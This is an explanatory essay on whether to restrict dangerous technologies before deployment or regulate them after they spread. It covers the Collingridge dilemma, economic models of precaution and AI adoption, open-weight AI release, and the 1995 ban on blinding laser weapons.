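# Restricting dangerous technologies before deployment versus regulating them after they spread

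## Why the timing of control is a problem

A government or a profession can restrict a dangerous technology before anyone deploys it, or while few people hold it, by banning it, halting work on it, requiring a licence or limiting access. This is pre-emptive restriction. Post-diffusion regulation comes after the technology has spread from its first makers to many users and makers, when lawmakers write rules for it, make people liable for the damage it does, or ban it after all. Pre-emptive restriction relies on guesses about harm. Lawmakers who wait can use evidence, but by then too many people may have the technology, or depend on it, for anyone to change it.

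The motor car is a familiar example. In 1908 a country could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, because few people owned one. But nobody then could have forecast the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Today the harms are well known, but roads, suburbs, jobs and daily habits have developed around the car, which makes change slow and expensive.

### The Collingridge dilemma

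David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, used the car as an example of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, people could control the technology but do not know enough to justify doing so. Later, when people can see the harm, changing the technology is expensive and takes a long time (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called the early difficulty the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn" (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

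Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to control once they have spread because they become entrenched. They come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political explanation. The benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and they go to particular people and firms, while the harms tend to be unexpected and delayed, and everyone shares them. By the time the harms become plain, the people who gain from the technology already have a strong interest in defending it.

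The dilemma has exceptions, and over the past half-century regulators have controlled some technologies in time. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cut their emissions. Coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 23,600 deaths a year from respiratory illness in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, a fall that the *UCLA Law Review* article credits to tighter controls. New technologies do not always cause new kinds of harm, and in cases like these scientists already understood how pollutants form and travel. Regulators had less evidence to work with in civil aviation and nuclear power, where serious accidents are rare and have tangled causes. But competent organisations ran these systems, the risks were concentrated in a fairly small number of facilities or standard designs, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

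Regulators have done worse where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, and where the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. Even where the law does catch up, waiting is tolerable only if nothing collapses beyond repair in the meantime. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on reversibility, the degree to which later action can undo harm or spread.

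Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was also vague about where "early" ends and "late" begins. This matters because many technologies spend years in between, when people can foresee some effects and can still change some of the design. Croy contrasts the petrol car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990. The electric car was also new, but people forecasting its effects could draw on decades of experience with cars.

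### Collingridge's own answer

Collingridge thought control was possible. He expected little from better forecasting and concentrated on making control easier by keeping a technology changeable until its effects are known. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who saw error as a normal part of human reasoning. If mistakes are certain, a good decision is one that people can correct. Under Collingridge's test, people should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and any damage they cannot repair quickly and cheaply should be small.

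When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, planners should prefer options with low fixed costs, because they lose less if they have to abandon them. They should also prefer many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners forecast high demand, to be safe, and build for it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which makes the forecast look correct, and smaller or more efficient systems are never properly tested.

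The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki recommends a related approach called "experimental governance", in which regulators and developers work together from an early stage, test their arrangements and revise them often.

Croy raises a serious objection to Collingridge. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there was anything to monitor. Collingridge's remedy therefore requires some of the forecasting he had given up on. Croy proposes a more modest version, in which some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt worry that applying Collingridge's criteria strictly might mean nobody develops new technologies at all. Genus and Stirling see a tension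 between Collingridge's preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large and rapid change.

Keeping decisions reversible also helps least where the stakes are highest, because it depends on somebody being able to undo the mistake. The 2023 Just Security essay *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises this difficulty for AI, comparing the reliance on reversible decisions to shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted. If a technology has no reversible version, people have to decide early, when they know least about it. They then disagree about whether doubt should favour restraint (the precautionary principle) or going ahead (permissionless innovation).

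### Jasanoff's objection to the "law lag"

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, rejects the view that law lags behind technology, though the dilemma is easy to read that way. *Making Order* (Jasanoff, 2007) traces this view to the American sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in the 1920s that institutions develop at different speeds and that the slower ones are always out of step with the faster ones. Jasanoff observes that lawyers are among the view's keenest supporters, partly because judges prefer to present new ideas as old ones.

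Jasanoff's main example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that no decision about patents would stop scientists from probing the unknown, any more than King Canute could command the tides. Jasanoff argues that the judges described themselves as bystanders while helping to create an industry, because their ruling in effect recognised a new kind of commodity and opened the door to new investment and research. She returned to the theme in her Clarendon Law Lectures in November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026).

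In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, Doezema and Frahm (2023) apply the argument to AI. From about 2017, governments wrote national strategies to promote AI, and some offered tax breaks to AI companies. In May 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $140 million investment in seven new AI research institutes. On this account, AI got ahead of regulation partly because governments had helped develop it and created the conditions for it to spread.

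The objection weakens the dilemma's claim about early control more than its claim about late control. Governments already make decisions about funding, patents and liability while a technology is new, so they are not simply waiting for evidence. Their guesses about its benefits are often no firmer than anyone's guesses about its harms, and a government that will not restrict a technology for lack of evidence may be subsidising it on evidence just as thin. But the objection does little to show that late control is easy. If a patent ruling helps to build an industry, the industry comes to depend on the ruling as well, and the technology becomes more entrenched.

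### Stages and tools of control

A technology usually passes through research, development, deployment and diffusion, and different controls suit each stage. Restricting a technology before deployment and regulating it after it spreads fall toward opposite ends of this sequence.

| Stage | What exists | Tools that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Ideas and experiments in a few laboratories | A research halt, including a moratorium, which is a temporary halt meant to last until researchers answer stated questions; licences for laboratories |
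| Development | Prototypes, designs and production methods | A ban on making the thing; a licence to make it; export controls on equipment, materials or know-how |
| Deployment | A product on sale or in service | Product rules, such as safety standards or approval before sale; a ban on certain uses |
| Diffusion | Many users, many makers and many copies | Liability, which makes those who cause damage pay for it; criminal law against particular acts; a ban on use or possession |

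With each step down the table, the authorities know more about the harm but have more people to control. A research halt may need a few dozen laboratories to agree. Criminal law has to cover anyone who might misuse the product, and the authorities usually enforce it after someone has done so, although the threat of punishment deters some people.

A tool can fit more than one row. An export control can slow development abroad while the product is sold freely at home. Liability applies only once damage has occurred, but a firm that expects to pay for accidents may design a safer product from the start. Countries also reach the stages at different times. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015), in *CRISPR Democracy*, describe how Germany's parliament decided in 2011 to allow genetic testing of embryos before implantation only under tight conditions, including prior ethical review and the mother's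 informed consent. The rule came before the tests were widely available to German patients, but after clinics elsewhere had offered them for years.

The stage at which a technology is regulated also determines which questions people discuss. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut note that US policy came to regulate the products of genetic engineering rather than the process. Researchers faced little oversight in the laboratory beyond the rules for keeping organisms from escaping. Disputes over farming, patents and trade broke out after companies began selling genetically modified crops.

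### Three meanings of "it cannot be contained"

Opponents of early restriction often reply that a technology "cannot be contained". Containment means keeping a technology within a known set of holders, or keeping it from existing at all. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the dilemma with the popular image of a genie that is hard to put back in its bottle. The image is imprecise because the genie could stand for an idea, a factory or a finished product, and some of these are easier to control than others.

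People sometimes claim that nobody can suppress the knowledge, and Burger's remark about Canute is a version of this claim. Once scientists have published a method, others can read it, and rivals who learn only that something is possible know that the search is worth their time. The claim is often true, but it is weaker than it sounds because a person who knows how a thing works may be unable to make it.

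A different claim is that nobody can control the means of production. Whether this is true depends on what the technology requires. If making it requires an input or step that few actors control, a government can monitor or restrict that chokepoint. Nuclear energy involves specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* contrasts them with AI-based weapons, which seem likely to be neither. It also notes, however, that AI runs on computer hardware, which inspectors can examine, and that the United States already restricts the sale of high-performance chips to China.

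The last claim is that nobody can recall existing copies. A carmaker with a list of owners can recall a faulty model, but nobody has such a list for an organism that breeds in the wild or a file that thousands of strangers have saved. Each copy can also produce more.

The principles behind a weapon may be widely published while its ingredients remain under guard. Similarly, a company may be the only one able to make a product but be unable to recall what it has sold. The distinction between controlling production and recalling existing copies matters most for the timing of control. If production has a chokepoint but copies cannot be recalled, restriction has to come before release, and it has some chance of working. If there is no chokepoint either, a ban may delay the technology's spread only briefly, leaving governments mainly with rules on use and defences against the harm.

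### Training, weights and open release in AI

In current AI, the three claims apply to three different things: published research, computer chips and files. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. For a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, this takes many thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. The total amount of calculation is called the training compute. Running the finished model means using the weights to calculate an answer to a request, which takes only a tiny fraction of the training compute. Training therefore produces a file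 that people can copy and run on far less equipment than the developer needed to create it.

Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts, or change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them, including by further training that removes safeguards. A developer that later discovers a danger can stop offering the download and publish a corrected version, but the copies on other people's machines will keep working as before.

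## When it pays to act before harm appears

Economists studied whether to restrict something early or remedy the harm later long before anyone applied the question to AI. Their models help show which quantities matter, such as the chance of a disaster and the share of the damage that later action could undo. Many disputes about precaution are about one or two of these quantities. People can rarely measure them, so the models alone cannot determine when to act.

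### Liability after harm, or rules before it

Liability encourages a firm to spend money on safety only if it expects to pay for the damage it causes, while a safety rule forces it to spend the money either way. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between the two depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

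A factory owner usually knows more about the factory than an official does, which is often a reason to rely on liability rather than safety rules. An official who cannot examine every factory has to set one standard for all of them, so firms that pose less risk than average spend too much on safety and firms that pose more spend too little. Sometimes the official knows more, for example about how poisonous a chemical is, and a rule can then protect the public from a firm's mistake.

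The case for regulating in advance is stronger when a firm might be unable to pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a firm weighs the cost of taking care against the payment it expects to make. The expected payment is the probability of an accident, times the probability of a lawsuit, times the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. A firm that could cause £100 million of damage, but owns only £20 million and would be sued half the time, will take only as much care as if the damage were £10 million and a lawsuit were certain.

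Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence that this problem affects behaviour in environmental cases. One remedy is to make firms buy insurance, so that they pay for expected losses in advance through risk-based premiums. This requires that the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Firms can also escape lawsuits when harm is slow, widely scattered or hard to trace. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes this as a reason to regulate AI in advance, since its harms, like harms to privacy or public health, may stay latent for some time.

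As for running costs, courts cost money mainly when harm occurs and somebody sues, while inspectors cost money every year.

Shavell concluded that liability suits most everyday accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Using both is often best. If firms also face liability, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the firms that pose the greatest risks will choose to exceed it. This stops working if firms are too poor, or too unlikely to be sued, for liability to influence them. Developers of a technology that could cause a catastrophe are close to that situation, because the loss could exceed any company's assets. However, they may still know far more about the technology than the officials who write the rules.

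### The value of waiting

Shavell's model leaves out learning over time. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a stretch of wilderness, that people will understand better later. They showed that waiting to make such a decision has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explained the idea with a two-period model.

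As an invented example, suppose a dam would earn 10 in the first period. In the second, it has an even chance of earning 50 or losing 30, depending on how valuable the flooded valley turns out to be, so it earns 10 on average. A planner who ignores the chance to learn more compares 20 from building now with 10 from building later, and builds now. A planner who waits will learn the valley's value and build only if the dam would earn 50. Waiting is therefore worth half of 50, or 25, which is more than the 20 from building now. The first planner undervalued waiting by 15, which is the quasi-option value.

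If the dam earned 20 in the first period, building now would be worth 30 and would be the right choice, even though nobody could undo it. Arrow and Fisher wrote explicitly that irreversibility counts against an action but does not rule it out. Irreversibility can also count against a restriction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that a policy's costs may be irreversible too, as when firms buy equipment that has only one use.

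The argument for waiting is strongest when information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead with the project. Fisher and Hanemann contrasted this "independent learning" with "dependent learning", in which the project itself produces the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, while biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without anyone clearing the forest. They thought independent learning was often the more realistic assumption when environmental costs were uncertain. They added that, even with dependent learning, the argument for waiting depends heavily on how much development it takes to learn something useful, which may be only a few wells.

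### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

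Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, and each quiet year makes it look less likely. In the simplest version, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are what the sector would produce with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which those technologies improve. μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. δ is damage as a multiple of the sector's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the yearly risk of a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back, multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the old technology's future output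 plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output.

In an example by Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of disaster, with an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Half the sectors that had switched to it would be unable to return to the old technology, which improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to bring it to every sector. At 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60.

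Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage from a disaster also grows faster and the loss from a short delay is smaller relative to the huge benefits still to come. Under the formula, a technology that improves by 3.8 per cent a year should enter its first sectors after roughly 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower-improving one, but it should reach the most dangerous sectors later than the slower one does. If nothing has gone wrong by year 20, the estimated chance of disaster will have fallen from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

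Faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it later only if the potential damage is large. If the harm in a sector is smaller than the output from the new technology, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, although a gradual start is still best.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed information about each one. A simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, keeps the technology out of the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until it looks safer and lets firms in other sectors decide freely whether to adopt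 it.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the quantities behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. The most direct challenge has been to their assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology.

### Gans's reply

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this assumption "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he replaced it with learning by doing. In the first of his model's two periods, the chance of detecting a harm equals the level of adoption, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses the technology.

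Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 40 of damage in each period. Full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period, since the benefit is 10 and the expected damage is 12. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it if it is. This makes the second period worth 7 on average, for an expected gain of 5 over the two periods. If nobody could withdraw the technology, full adoption would lose 2 on average in each period.

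Gans compared early adoption under each kind of learning with what a regulator would choose if no learning were possible:

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People learn through use | Adopt faster | Slower if the regulator expects a net benefit; possibly faster if it expects a net loss |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Slower if the regulator expects a net benefit; no change if it expects a net loss |

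A pessimistic regulator would otherwise adopt nothing, so a limited trial may be worth its cost even if nobody can undo it.

Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves much the same in use as in the test, as drugs and building materials often do, but less well when its effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI, for example, may make pupils harder to assess and less motivated, but it may also give them new ways to learn, and a short test could miss the longer-term effect. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the paper, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to judge without real use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only after deployment, and that lawmakers should pay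 more attention to remedies after harm occurs.

Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Testers can check before release whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but they cannot check in the same way how a million pupils will use it for homework. The case for delay is stronger for dangerous capabilities that testers know to look for than for gradual social effects. Wide release is also a poor way to learn about a harm that nobody can reverse. In a June 2024 column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans accepted that AI's unintended consequences may be hard to reverse, and proposed small experiments instead of a pause. Fisher and Hanemann's example of exploratory wells supports a similar approach, provided that a small trial can reveal the harm and does not itself let the technology spread.

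### A worked example

A simple inequality brings these arguments together. It is an illustration, not a published result. If delaying a technology costs society a benefit B, the delay is worthwhile when

h × q × p × (1 − r) × L > B

Here p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, L is the loss if it is, and r is the share of that loss that later action could undo. The variable q is the chance that the delay reveals the danger, and h is the share of the restriction that holds despite evasion or refusal to take part.

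Suppose the delay costs 10, and there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 200. The delay has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the danger.

| Share of loss that later action can undo (r) | Share of restriction that holds (h) | Value of delay | Cost of delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.6 | 10 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 10 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | No |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows. When people can repair nine-tenths of the damage afterwards, it is better to deploy the technology and fix what goes wrong. When they can repair none of it, delaying is better, but only if enough people comply. With these figures, delaying becomes the worse choice once less than 62.5 per cent of the restriction holds.

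The formula gives no value to a delay in which nobody learns anything, however great the danger, so a pause needs a research programme. It leaves out another use of delay, which is time to build defences. It also gives a one in ten chance of losing 200 the same weight as a one in 10,000 chance of losing 200,000. People disagree about whether the two risks should count equally, and in the second case hardly anyone can tell whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

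### The precautionary principle

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, goes further by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

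The best argument for the principle is that a society that delays a safe technology loses some years of benefit but can still adopt it later, while a society that releases a dangerous one may never recover what it loses. A lack of evidence of harm is also poor reassurance about a new product, because slow harms have not had time to appear. And the developer, who profits from the release and usually knows most about the product, is better placed than the public to pay for the tests. In terms of the inequality, defenders of precaution believe that L is large and r is small, and they do not want p treated as zero just because it is uncertain.

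Kentaro Toyama, who studies the social effects of digital technology at the University of Michigan, adds that B is often small. In *Bring on the Technology Bans*, Toyama (2019) asks whether one-hour delivery by drone is worth a sky full of drones when people could wait a day. Toyama also notes that technology companies can afford to outlast their critics. Bans and moratoriums would make the companies seek permission first. The argument is more persuasive for delivery drones than for a tool that might speed up medical research, where each year of delay could lead to deaths.

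### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and notes that a technology cannot be un-invented.

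In the main thought experiment of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear physics had turned out differently and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other scientists would make the same discovery. Governments could hardly confiscate all the glass and metal in the world. Threats of punishment would not stop the few people willing to destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves. Even if only one person in a million were like this, there would be enough of them to bring down civilisation.

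Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", which combines weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

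Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning. They lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. International agreements take years to negotiate, and protection could be needed soon after the first clear sign of a danger, or even before it. In the inequality, this is the case where L is enormous and r is close to zero.

But the features that make a black ball dangerous also make it hard to ban. If the ingredients are everywhere, h is close to zero as well. Bostrom therefore expects little from restricting research in general, and thinks that halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. He supports avoiding particularly dangerous lines of work and tries to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the threats they guard against. He calls this differential technological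 development.

Bostrom concludes that preventing the worst cases would require near-total surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor for suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Some dangers would also require a global authority able to overrule states. Bostrom acknowledges that a despot could use these powers to prevent rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He does not claim that the protection would be worth that risk. His argument is conditional, so its strength depends on how likely his vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true.

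### What restriction itself can cost

Critics of precaution reply that restriction also carries risks, which people tend to notice less. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly through trial and error. If a technology must be proven safe before anyone tries it, people can't learn from the small failures that trials would have produced. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers nobody predicted. Resources spent guarding against the wrong danger are not available when a different one arrives.

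Wildavsky's dispute with the precautionary side is mostly about q and r. He doubted that planners who wait will learn which danger is real, and he thought that a wealthy, adaptable society could recover from most mistakes. He accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. His reliance on trial and error, like Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions, works less well where society might not recover from the first error.

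The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction both carry risks and a rule against taking risks forbids both. A slow approval process keeps harmful drugs off the market but also keeps useful drugs from patients who need them. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives clear advice because they look at only some of the risks. His objection concerns B, which has to include the deaths and injuries that a restriction causes. He still supports a narrower principle for potential catastrophes, under which governments would pay for some margin of safety even when they cannot estimate the odds. His criticism largely doesn't apply to the mild Rio wording, which already specifies cost-effective measures.

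Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models unless those who want to stop them make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He would deal with problems as they arise, through lawsuits, existing law, competition and social pressure. He also argues that policy built around worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. Thierer thus puts p lower than the precautionary side does, and both r and B higher. His remedies are the ones Shavell found weakest when a firm cannot pay for the harm or is unlikely to be sued.

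Relying on liability can discourage innovation too. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability law. Even so, in a separate working paper on regulating new technologies, Gans found that liability and other remedies after harm do better than restricting a technology beforehand in many of the situations he modelled.

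Some measures are useful whichever side has the better estimate of the danger. Gans recommends investing in ways to limit harm, such as cybersecurity, and funding alternative designs so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. Both raise r. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock, argues that the stakes and uncertainty already justify building the capacity to regulate transformative AI. Trained inspectors and working channels between governments would raise h by making a later restriction more likely to hold. They also cost far less than a halt, though a government with the means to restrict a technology may still do so at the wrong time.

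## Blinding lasers and landmines, banned before and after use

In the autumn of 1995, governments met in Vienna to revise the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause excessive injury. They discussed anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or pulls a tripwire, and lasers designed to blind soldiers. Armies had used such mines for more than a century, while the lasers had barely left the laboratory. The conference banned the lasers but, as the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI recorded, did not finish its work on mines. In 1997, 122 countries signed a separate treaty banning mines. Five European states have since left the mine treaty, while no state has left the laser ban.

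### How governments came to ban blinding lasers

The eye's lens focuses a laser beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and the beam can burn the retina beyond repair. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland tried to have an international Red Cross conference declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few interested states objected and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

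Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, held four meetings of experts on blinding laser weapons. Specialists in lasers and eye medicine studied what the weapons would do at battlefield distances. Doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. At the last meeting, participants disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited the weapons, but most favoured a specific treaty rule.

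Most governments remained indifferent to blinding lasers. They had called the Vienna conference to deal with mines, and Sweden had to press hard to get a new weapon discussed at all. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser ban. Only the United States opposed one outright, but the conference was likely to require consensus, so a single opponent could have blocked the ban.

Two new products then helped the campaign, Doswald-Beck thought, because officials could no longer believe that blinding lasers were far off or that only a few armies would have them. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, and its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major use. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. It was officially meant to jam optical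 equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

American policy changed within months. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published details of ten US laser programmes in May 1995. It also reported that the United States had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War without using them, and that American military lawyers considered intentional blinding legal. The Pentagon began a high-level review, and 51 members of Congress wrote in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and backed a treaty against them. In October, during the talks, the Pentagon ordered the army to cancel the rifle-mounted system. China, which had not taken a public position before the conference, agreed to negotiate.

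The conference adopted the ban, Protocol IV to the convention, on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. In a statement included in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the Red Cross called it the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon before anyone deployed it on the battlefield. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because Britain had put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrawn it. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) also reported a Red Cross account of an American soldier in the Gulf War who was blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder. The only deployed blinding laser that Doswald-Beck (1996) named was the British device.

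### What Protocol IV prohibits

Article 1 of the protocol prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The rule covers people looking with the naked eye or through glasses or contact lenses, but not people looking through binoculars or a gunsight.

Countries may still develop, make and stockpile the weapons. Ten states at the conference wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol also has no inspections, no duty to disclose existing weapons and no sanctions for violations.

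Armies may keep the lasers they use to measure distances and mark targets. Article 3 exempts blindness caused as a side effect of legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment. Article 2 requires countries to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their troops. Britain and the United States wanted this duty to fall on governments because they feared a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges.

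Dazzlers, which are meant to temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, also remain legal. But Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. A laser's legality therefore depends on what it was designed to do, even though the injury it causes depends largely on the beam's power and the victim's distance from it.

Doswald-Beck found another weakness in the exemption for optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. She argued that nobody could reasonably call this blinding a side effect, but the wording leaves room for a government to claim that it is.

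The protocol also defines blindness narrowly. The loss of sight must be irreversible and seriously disabling, which the protocol equates with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale measures blur and is unsuitable for laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. The definition also seems to exclude a soldier who loses the sight of one eye but keeps good vision in the other.

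### Compliance since 1995

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties, including China, Russia and the United States, which joined in 2009. No government has admitted to using a weapon designed to blind people permanently, and no war has produced the large numbers of blinded soldiers that the Red Cross feared. But there are no inspections, so outsiders learn about possible violations mainly from victims, rival governments and the press.

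Norinco's weapon may have remained in production and use after the negotiations. In 1996 Doswald-Beck saw signs that the company had withdrawn it from the market, but later press reports said that Norinco made about two dozen before stopping around 2000, and that North Korean troops aimed one at American helicopters in 2003.

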